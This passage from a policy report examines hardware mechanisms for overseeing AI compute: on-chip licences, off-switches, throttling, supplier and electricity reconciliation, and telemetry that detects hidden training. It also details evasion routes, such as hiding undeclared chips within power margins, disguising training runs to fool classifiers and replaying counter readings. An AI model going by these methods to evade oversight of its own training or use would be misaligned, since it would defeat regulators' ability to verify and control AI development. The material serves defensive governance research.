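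The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the chip it monitors. An open-source version would let outsiders look for hidden functions without seeing the AI chip's design. The processor could, for example, issue a signed statement that a training run had stayed below a limit while keeping the model secret. It could also check the chip's work by repeating samples of it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that checking one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU would take about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power.

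In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This makes the processor harder to deceive, but it has to be fast enough not to slow the chip. Ansari notes that researchers haven't yet worked out how much this design would reduce performance.

The enclosure is difficult to engineer. It could be designed so that a breach leaves visible evidence for an inspector or triggers a circuit that permanently disables the chip. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest US security rating for cryptographic modules, and they think a well-equipped state could probably break into even the best current enclosures. Opening the enclosure for repairs weakens its security, so one answer is to seal in a few spare chips. That is easier with Nvidia's 72-GPU system than with TPUs,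 because Google connects TPUs in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, but a complete system would need other functions too. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among ideas without working prototypes, so the 2027 target now looks unachievable.

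### Off-switches throughout the chip

A licence check in one place gives an attacker one place to attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of independent "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data, and works as follows:

1. The block has no usage allowance when the chip starts.
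2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the designer has built into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops its function when none is left.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The block also contains no secret for a thief to extract, because a public key can only check signatures. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

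Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and attempts to learn secrets from a chip's power use. But even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 would use only 1.5% of the H100's transistors.

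Running the licence service could be harder than finding space on the chip. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day. If the service failed for longer than the licences lasted, the chips would stop, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and backup copies of the keys in several places. His proposal exists only on paper so far.

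### Slowing a chip gradually

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing AI work when a system may be misbehaving but nobody is sure enough to shut down the whole chip. The design does this by restricting the chip's internal memory. One of its four controls shrinks the cache, a small, fast memory that the computing units share. The others delay requests to the cache, limit how quickly it sends data, or reduce how many parts of another fast memory the units can use at once.

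In a simulation of an Nvidia A100, the effect of the controls depended on what the language model was doing. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size made the model 80% slower at processing a prompt but only 3% slower at writing the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect, slowing writing by 80% and prompt processing by 3%. Most of the scientific, graphics and other non-AI programs in the tests lost much less speed.

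Each control needed at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. Performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. These are the most detailed measurements for any of the enforcement proposals, but they come from a simulator and cover only running finished models, not training them. Ma and colleagues expect similar results on other GPUs. They did not test custom chips, where the controls may need a different design. Google's first TPU, for example, had no cache of this kind, and software managed its fast memory directly.

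### How close the proposals are to use

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rated each on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working version, and a "near-term" one could be built by engineers without new research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is something nobody has a clear way to build.

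| Proposal | What it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signed activity reports | firmware and software, if the chip has suitable keys and counters | requires R&D |
| Offline licence | firmware, if the chip has secure boot | near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist a state |
| Limit on linked chips | new silicon, or limits in the network equipment | speculative in the chip; near-term in the network |
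| FlexHEG | an extra processor and a sealed enclosure | requires R&D |
| Off-switches throughout the chip | new silicon | requires R&D |
| Graded throttling | new silicon | not rated |

Ansari based the ratings on published research, not tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Most of the mechanisms that can be deployed now, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls, need no change to the chip.

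How secure a mechanism must be depends on whom it is meant to restrict. Ansari expects commercial companies to try to bypass it mostly by exploiting weak firmware checks and flaws in the licence software, which existing techniques can largely prevent. A state could open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The state would do better to tamper with the design or production line once, which would affect every chip.

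### One licence on two kinds of chip

If the US government required offline licences for all new AI chips above a certain speed, the scheme would need a licence key, which signs permission to use a chip, and a firmware key, which signs the code that checks for permission.

| Task | GPU that Nvidia sells | TPU that Google keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Set the requirement | the government | the government |
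| Write the detailed specification | Nvidia | Google, probably with Broadcom |
| Hold the licence key | a regulator or Nvidia | a regulator |
| Hold the firmware key | Nvidia | presumably Google |
| Install the firmware | the GPU's owner | Google |
| Pay for it | Nvidia, then its customers | Google, and perhaps its cloud customers |
| Obtain licences | the GPU's owner | Google |

The firmware key matters most because Google could use it to sign a version of the firmware without the licence check. The owner of an Nvidia GPU has neither key, so it would have to break the chip's security to avoid the licence. To stop Google from removing the check, its chips could refuse any firmware that wasn't signed by both Google and the regulator. The regulator would then have to review every update, and a slow review could delay urgent security fixes. Existing TPUs may be unable to require a second signature,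 since chips often have the first part of secure boot built permanently into the silicon. In that case, a licence that restricted Google itself would need a new chip.

The cost depends largely on when the designer adds the function. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre process and more than $700 million at 3 nanometres and below. Making a new version of a finished chip just to add a licence would therefore be very expensive, but adding it to a chip already in development should cost far less. If the extra design and testing cost $20 million, a company that made five million chips would pay $4 per chip, and one that made 200,000 would pay $100. Ironwood costs $5,000 to make, so an extra $100 would be 2%. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data-centre owners might accept a total cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to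 satisfy a regulation.

The function would take years to reach most of the chips in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the new hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that chips without it would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Work that began now would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, finishing between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide use, which would mean finishing between mid-2032 and late 2034.

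Rapid growth would help new chips dominate. If sales of computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the function from a certain date, chips without it would account for 40% of all computing power ever sold after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But a tiny fraction of those older chips would still be enough for a training run above California's threshold.

Custom chips could be faster or slower to change than Nvidia's. Meta releases new MTIA chips often, which gives it frequent chances to add a function, but it may be too late to add anything substantial to the generations it has already announced. The replacement estimate is based on Nvidia's chips, and a company that uses its own chips for less demanding work, as Meta does for ranking posts, may keep them much longer.

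### The advantages of controlling the whole system

Google could introduce a firmware function much faster than Nvidia because it controls the TPU, the server and the software, and could test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. Nvidia has to persuade thousands of owners to install new firmware, and some of them may be the people a regulator is looking for. Google already uses a hardware-enabled mechanism to remotely verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

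That system protects Google from attackers, so Google has a strong reason to make it work. A licence or an activity report for a regulator would restrict Google or reveal something about its business. The same engineers would build these controls, but Google would have little reason to look for weaknesses in the design. Even an honest company might choose the version that caused the fewest interruptions over the one that was hardest to evade.

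BIS could offer chip companies exemptions from export controls in return for building in these controls. In October 2023, it asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of large models and said it could exempt chips with such functions. CNAS recommended a similar bargain, in which new restrictions would not apply to chips with approved security features. This could appeal to Nvidia, which would gain customers. Google would gain less from TPUs it keeps, especially since US companies can already send chips to countries such as Singapore without a licence if they file reports. BIS also can't apply licence conditions to chips that never leave the United States, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to cover those.

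Nvidia's work would not transfer directly to TPUs or Trainium. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and networks among the main unsolved problems. Activity reports depend on a chip's specific counters, link limits on its network, and throttles on its memory system. Each designer would have to build and test its own version, and the regulator would need people who understood all of them.

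A common standard would reduce this work. CNAS wants the US standards agency NIST to develop one with industry and international standards bodies. The standard could define the format of licences and reports, the tests a chip must pass and what counts as an operation, without specifying the circuits. A regulator could then use the same software to read reports from TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Reaching agreement would be slow because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compete in AI, and each would prefer a standard close to its existing design. Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware signatures, is a promising precedent. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it together, and FlexHEG researchers have suggested it as a basis for the guarantee processor.

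### Parts that many chips share

Regulators could instead require the function in a part that many accelerators use. Broadcom could offer one security block to all its clients. Chip designers routinely buy blocks of circuitry from other companies, so adding another would be normal practice. If Broadcom and Marvell used the same block, most large custom designs could include it. The law would probably have to require this, since a client paying for the chip could otherwise ask them to leave the block out. Companies that do more of the work themselves, such as Amazon, would need to include it too.

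Before starting production, TSMC could check that a customer's layout contains an approved block, though it can't add one to the design. It could also give a regulator sample chips to take apart and compare with that layout. This would catch a designer that showed the regulator one design and manufactured another, but it would not reveal what firmware the designer later installed.

Controls could also be built into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, can encrypt traffic and can sometimes read the accelerator's memory. Amazon already uses its own cards to isolate customers from one another and, according to Petrie and Aarne, puts its cards into Nvidia's 72-GPU systems. A change to these cards could therefore cover chips that Amazon didn't design. But the cards don't carry traffic on the fast links within a group of chips. With TPUs, those links could carry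 all the traffic between 9,216 chips, which is enough chips for a training run above California's threshold.

A standard server-management module would be easier to replace and already measures power use. But the chip's main data doesn't pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

High-bandwidth memory may be the best place for these controls in the long run. Nearly all leading accelerators use it, and three companies make most of it. The memory holds the model while the chip works on it, so a processor built into the memory could take snapshots and check some of the calculations. Current memory has little or no computing ability, but manufacturers are trying to add it to improve performance. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the same processors for FlexHEG.

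A shared part would also make a single flaw more damaging. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use the same block, one flaw could let owners bypass the licence on most of the world's AI chips, or let an attacker shut them down, whereas a flaw in one company's own licence check would leave the others intact. Petrie's proposal reduces this risk by putting several kinds of security block in each chip, with different cryptography, but that brings back some of the extra design work.

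### The H20 dispute

Hardware controls can also make customers distrust a company. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had lifted a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier. Nvidia strongly denied that the chip had backdoors.

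The summons is not evidence that the H20 had such functions. China also had political and commercial reasons to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But the dispute shows that a chip can attract suspicion before any law requires a control, since the Chip Security Act was then still a bill, introduced two months earlier.

CSIS compares the dispute to the one over the Clipper chip in the 1990s. The US National Security Agency backed this encryption chip, which gave the government access to the keys. European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives without such access, and US companies lost sales and some of their reputation. CSIS expects foreign chipmakers to use the same argument against American AI chips with built-in controls.

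Hardware controls could also make chips less secure. A chip that regularly contacts an outside server gives attackers another way in, and if it can shut itself down, they could trigger the shutdown. Ansari lists several attacks that broke SGX, a secure area in Intel's processors that was meant to protect data even from the computer's owner.

Supporters reply that a control doesn't need a backdoor. CNAS contrasts the Clipper chip with the security module in Apple's iPhone, which blocks unauthorised software and deters theft while protecting the user's data. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the guarantee processor's design so that foreign buyers can inspect it. The original Chip Security Act also prohibited functions that weakened a chip's cybersecurity or disabled it without due process, according to CSIS.

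These replies are fairly convincing for location checks and signed reports, which need only limited information and can't stop a chip from working. They are weaker for licences and off-switches. A foreign buyer could inspect every circuit, find no secret function and still object that another government could shut down its data centre. Better engineering doesn't resolve that objection, because these controls are designed to make a shutdown possible.

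The objection matters less for custom chips that their designer keeps, because no foreign buyer needs reassuring. Foreign cloud customers might still worry, but a company that rents TPUs already depends on Google to keep them running. Google would worry instead that a fault in the licensing system could stop its own products and its customers' work. As Google sells more TPUs to other companies, its position will become more like Nvidia's.

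Some researchers would divide the power to issue licences among several governments, so that the United States could not shut down chips on its own. If every government had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. A majority vote would prevent this, but under a worldwide system, Amazon would still need foreign governments' approval to keep its Trainium chips running in Indiana.

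## Check a company that designs, runs and reports on its own chips

Laws that apply above a compute threshold depend on the developer's own count of the compute it used. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or detect an unreported training run. Chips that record their own work would help only if an overseer could trust the recorder, and a company that designs its own chips may also have designed the recorder.

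When a company sells AI chips to another company, an overseer can compare the seller's records with the buyer's. But Google controls the design, firmware, keys and usage logs of the TPUs it keeps, as well as any report to a regulator, so its records could all agree and still be wrong. Because Google controls the keys, a signature from one of these TPUs is about as trustworthy as a statement from Google.

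Two sets of records don't guarantee an honest count either. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented GPUs to Alibaba. Elizabeth Warren challenged him about this at a Senate hearing on 3 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Nvidia wanted to sell chips and Megaspeed wanted to buy them, so neither had a commercial reason to look hard for a discrepancy.

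### Evidence from outside the company

An overseer could still collect evidence that the company doesn't fully control.

| Evidence | What it reveals | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, packaging and memory records | how many chips exist | low, since suppliers already keep them | where the chips are and what they do |
| Site inspection | whether the declared chips are there | staff time and travel | sites that nobody has declared |
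| Electricity use | roughly how much hardware is running | low, since large sites already have meters | small differences, and the type of work |
| Taps on network links | whether data leaving the site matches the declared work | new devices and a lot of storage | work whose results stay inside |
| Chip telemetry | whether a chip is training a model | low for built-in counters, higher for outside probes | how large the model is |
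| Laboratory review of the design | what the chip can do and what its counters measure | expert staff, with access to trade secrets | firmware that the company installs later |

Supplier records are the best place to start, because TSMC and the memory makers are separate companies that bill for what they deliver. Broadcom is less independent, since Google probably provides more than half of Broadcom's AI chip revenue, based on Epoch AI's estimates. BIS doesn't routinely collect production figures for the largest designers, because its quarterly foundry reports leave out designers it has approved.

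The main limit on inspections is a shortage of staff. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use. Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could stage them or fake the video with AI. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar expects the agency would still be short of resources. BIS could accredit private auditors instead, though no such system exists yet. There are so few companies to audit that an auditor could lose much of its business if it lost Google as a client. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor, even if Google pays.

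An accredited laboratory that checks the design against finished chips could also keep some working chips as a reference. Without them, an overseer can't know what normal readings from a chip like Meta's MTIA look like.

### Reconciling chips and electricity

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two checks that an overseer could combine. Inspectors would count chips by their unique identifiers, then compare the electricity those chips should use with what the site actually draws.

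Suppose a foundry ships a million good dies for a custom chip with the same speed and power draw as Google's Ironwood TPU. Each chip needs one die, and the company declares 900,000 chips in its data centres. All the figures here are hypothetical except the speed and power draw.

| Step | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies shipped | 1,000,000 | foundry |
| Lost in packaging, at 5% | −50,000 | overseer's estimate |
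| Spares and chips in transit | −30,000 | the company |
| Expected in the data centres | 920,000 | calculation |
| Declared | 900,000 | the company |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | calculation |

The 20,000 unexplained chips don't prove that the company has lied. If packaging losses could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the expected number of chips ranges from 940,000, which is 40,000 more than the company declared, down to 900,000, which matches the declaration exactly.

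Undeclared chips can also go unnoticed in the company's electricity use. At 1,700 watts per chip, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads, 900,000 declared chips would draw about 1,680 megawatts at full load. They won't always run at full load, so if the overseer expects an average of 70% to 80%, any reading from about 1,180 to 1,350 megawatts looks normal. The declared chips would draw about 1,260 megawatts at 75%. Another 40,000 undeclared chips at full load would bring the total to about 1,340 megawatts, and the company would pass both checks.

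In 90 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak, those 40,000 chips could perform about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, more than five times the threshold in California's law. At a company with 20,000 chips, the same percentage gap would hide only about 900, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations. These checks are therefore least effective at the companies with the most computing power.

Better packaging records would help most. If the packaging company kept every scrapped part for inspectors to count, the overseer might know the losses to within a tenth of a percentage point. That would reduce the possible gap from 40,000 chips to 2,000, as long as inspectors also counted the spares. Memory records could expose some false claims about losses. If the chip designer said that 20,000 dies had failed before packaging but had bought memory for them, it would have to explain where the memory went. Memory records wouldn't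 expose a working chip that somebody recorded as scrap after the memory was attached.

Inspectors would need to look for extra chips as well as missing ones. They could pick chips at random from the racks and look them up on the declared list. If the 40,000 undeclared chips were spread evenly among the others, checking 100 chips would give about a 99% chance of finding at least one. But a company that meant to hide them would probably keep them in a separate room or building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of other data-centre equipment for their records.

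### Telemetry experiments on GPUs

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. In 2026, researchers tested whether they could tell from a GPU's readings that it was training a model, without access to the model or its data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs, including ones for power draw, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Some runs trained AI models, some used finished ones, and others did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, told training apart from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

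Training is recognisable partly because it takes about three times as much arithmetic, and therefore energy, as running the model on the same text.

The researchers then tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguises, such as mixing short bursts of training with long stretches of inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. It averaged 95.2% on disguises it hadn't been trained on, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. Its detection rate for those was between 43% and 87%. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several GPUs, a setup that matters more for large models, but no test used more than eight GPUs at once.

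False alarms could still be a problem at a large site. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second readings taken when no training was happening. At a site with 100,000 chips running finished models, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. An overseer would have to look for chips that were flagged repeatedly.

The results also depend on authentic counter readings. A GPU's owner controls the software that reads the counters, and could send an old recording from a permitted job while the chip does something else. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections: a way to read the counters that the owner can't alter, signed readings that nobody can reuse, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine.

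An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to sort the work into training, inference and non-AI computing, with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model's parameters.

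They also tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, which trained only a small set of added parameters between stretches of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a company using them on 40,000 hidden chips would get the work of only about 12,000 to 29,000.

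The probe has to be inside the data centre, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need to monitor the probe continuously. They tested one GPU, with models of up to 21 billion parameters.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters. In one test, they filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, they sent the chip a request that it could complete quickly only if the data was still there. When the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead, the response took at least 350 milliseconds longer. This could help show that a supposedly idle chip wasn't running a large model. It is less practical for a chip in use, because the test data takes up memory that the model needs. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the test would give a wrong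 result.

A company like Google trains models all the time, so an overseer needs to know how much training it does and whether it has reported all of it, not just whether training is happening. A classifier that detects training would be more useful at a site where Google had said it only ran finished models. Even there, Google could generate text for reinforcement learning, which would look like ordinary inference but count towards California's threshold.

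### Repeating the experiments on a TPU or Trainium

All three experiments used Nvidia GPUs. Repeating the first on another chip wouldn't take much computing, since Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 GPU-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. Outsiders can rent TPUs and Trainium chips. If Google or Amazon gave them suitable counter readings, they could test whether a cloud company would notice a customer's hidden training.

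They would need documentation for those counters and a new set of recorded runs. The GPU classifier worked almost perfectly on a GPU model it hadn't seen, but only after training on the eight others. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A TPU differs much more from any Nvidia GPU than Nvidia's GPUs do from each other, so researchers should expect to start again.

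A test of whether Google could hide its own training would be harder to set up. The evaders in the GPU experiments could change their programs but not the chip, whereas Google could also change the TPU's firmware and so alter the counter readings. In a realistic test, the person playing the evader would need to know the TPU well enough to do this. The test should also use at least one full group of 256 Ironwoods, since an eight-chip test might not show how a large group behaves.

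The power probe may be harder to attach to a TPU than to the H200 in the experiment, which had separate power cables that were easy to reach. Until recently, researchers would also have needed Google's permission to open a rack, but other companies are now installing TPUs, and one of them could provide access instead. No outsider can rent or buy Meta's MTIA or OpenAI's first chip, so a test on either would need the designer's cooperation or a legal order.

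The memory test would also need changes. An overseer has to know how quickly a chip can answer when it keeps the data in its own memory, which is another reason for a laboratory to keep reference chips. If the designer supplied the expected time and set it too long, a chip could move the data elsewhere and still answer in time.

### A domestic regulator and a rival state

Even without trusting Google's chips, a US regulator with the right legal powers could order Google to hand over its logs, question the engineers who ran a job and compare their answers with TSMC's records. Lying to a federal agency is a crime. Ansari argues that hardware for checking chip use should aim to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, as in international nuclear inspections. Inspectors would need to be able to tell if somebody had interfered with a device, but the device wouldn't have to withstand every attack.

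Suppose instead that the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs. China couldn't prosecute Google for lying, and the United States couldn't subpoena SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips. Neither government would believe a signed report from the other's hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't altered a chip during design or manufacture. Nobody can repair such a change once the chip is in use.

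Their proposal monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. A device on the cables calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that enters or leaves.
2. The other country receives the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
3. The company watches a copy of everything the device sends, to make sure that only hashes leave.
4. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility.
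5. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same results.

Glass splitters make the copies by dividing the light in a fibre, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. If the company has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

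The first four steps work equally well for TPUs, Ascends and GPUs, but the last one doesn't. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and Monfared and colleagues propose using these differences to identify a GPU model. A job from a TPU may therefore give slightly different results on an Nvidia GPU. The secure facility could install TPUs, but then China would have to trust them. It could instead accept small differences, but Google might be able to hide information in them.

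The device is meant to stop the company from getting a secretly trained model out of the data centre. It wouldn't detect the training itself, and it does nothing about a second data centre that the company hasn't declared. To find an undeclared data centre, a country would need other evidence, such as construction records, whistleblower reports or infrared images of waste heat. Domestic regulators can use the same evidence and can also get a warrant to search the building.

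O'Gara and colleagues point out that companies and governments may race ahead if they suspect their rivals of breaking the rules. An agreement between rivals therefore needs evidence that convinces both sides, while a domestic regulator only has to convince itself and, if necessary, a court. Ansari found that the hardware most useful for a treaty, such as chips that reliably meter their own work, is also the furthest from ready.

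### Evaluators in the current US bills

Of the three major bills on advanced AI under discussion in Congress in early December, only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that these evaluators would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations.

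The SAFE AI Act's closest provision to hardware lets the government require companies to stay within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the main inputs, so the government could presumably use this provision to limit it. To enforce a limit, the government would need a count of the company's chips and a way to check that count. Hashim and colleagues mention no power to inspect chips or demand suppliers' records. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, doesn't mention one either. It lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

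The sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, so they could still add such a power. It would need to cover suppliers as well as developers, because an evaluator inside Google would otherwise see only Google's records. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

As introduced in the U.S. Senate, an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a federal testing programme and require a plan with proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. But the plan wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

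An evaluator also has to be free to report bad news. The SAFE AI Act would give some of its powers to the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office. Because there are only a few companies to supervise, political pressure in favour of one could affect a large share of the country's computing power.

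The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A regulator could ask these auditors to check the developers' computing power too, although the auditors would need different skills and access to suppliers' records.

### Supervising a few large firms

The strongest argument that integrated companies are easier to supervise is that a regulator could get to know each one well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and a regulator could do the same at the largest AI data centres. Inspectors could learn how Google schedules its TPUs and notice changes. This would be far harder with thousands of Nvidia's customers. Google also has far more to lose from cheating than a shell company.

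This case assumes that inspectors would see the original logs, not a summary prepared by the company. It also assumes that cheating would carry a real risk of discovery. The reconciliation example doesn't support that assumption, because 40,000 chips could be missing from the records. But a company would need many people to install, power and use that many chips in secret, and any of them could report it. A whistleblower programme would therefore be a cheap way to supplement the physical checks.

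The strongest argument that these companies are harder to supervise is that they control most of the instruments used to check them. If Google writes the firmware, a false reading may look exactly like a true one, and few outsiders know the chip well enough to tell. The firmware problem exists with every custom chip. Outsiders are learning more about TPUs, but not about chips that only their designer has. Google doesn't control TSMC's production records or the electricity meter, and it would be much harder to make those match a false reading as well.

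A very large fleet of chips is hard to check even if none of them are custom. If Microsoft owned 900,000 Nvidia GPUs, a 4% error in its inventory would be large enough to hide a major training run. Nvidia's invoices would help narrow the error. For a custom chip, an overseer could get much of the same information by requiring TSMC, the packaging companies and the memory makers to report what they deliver.
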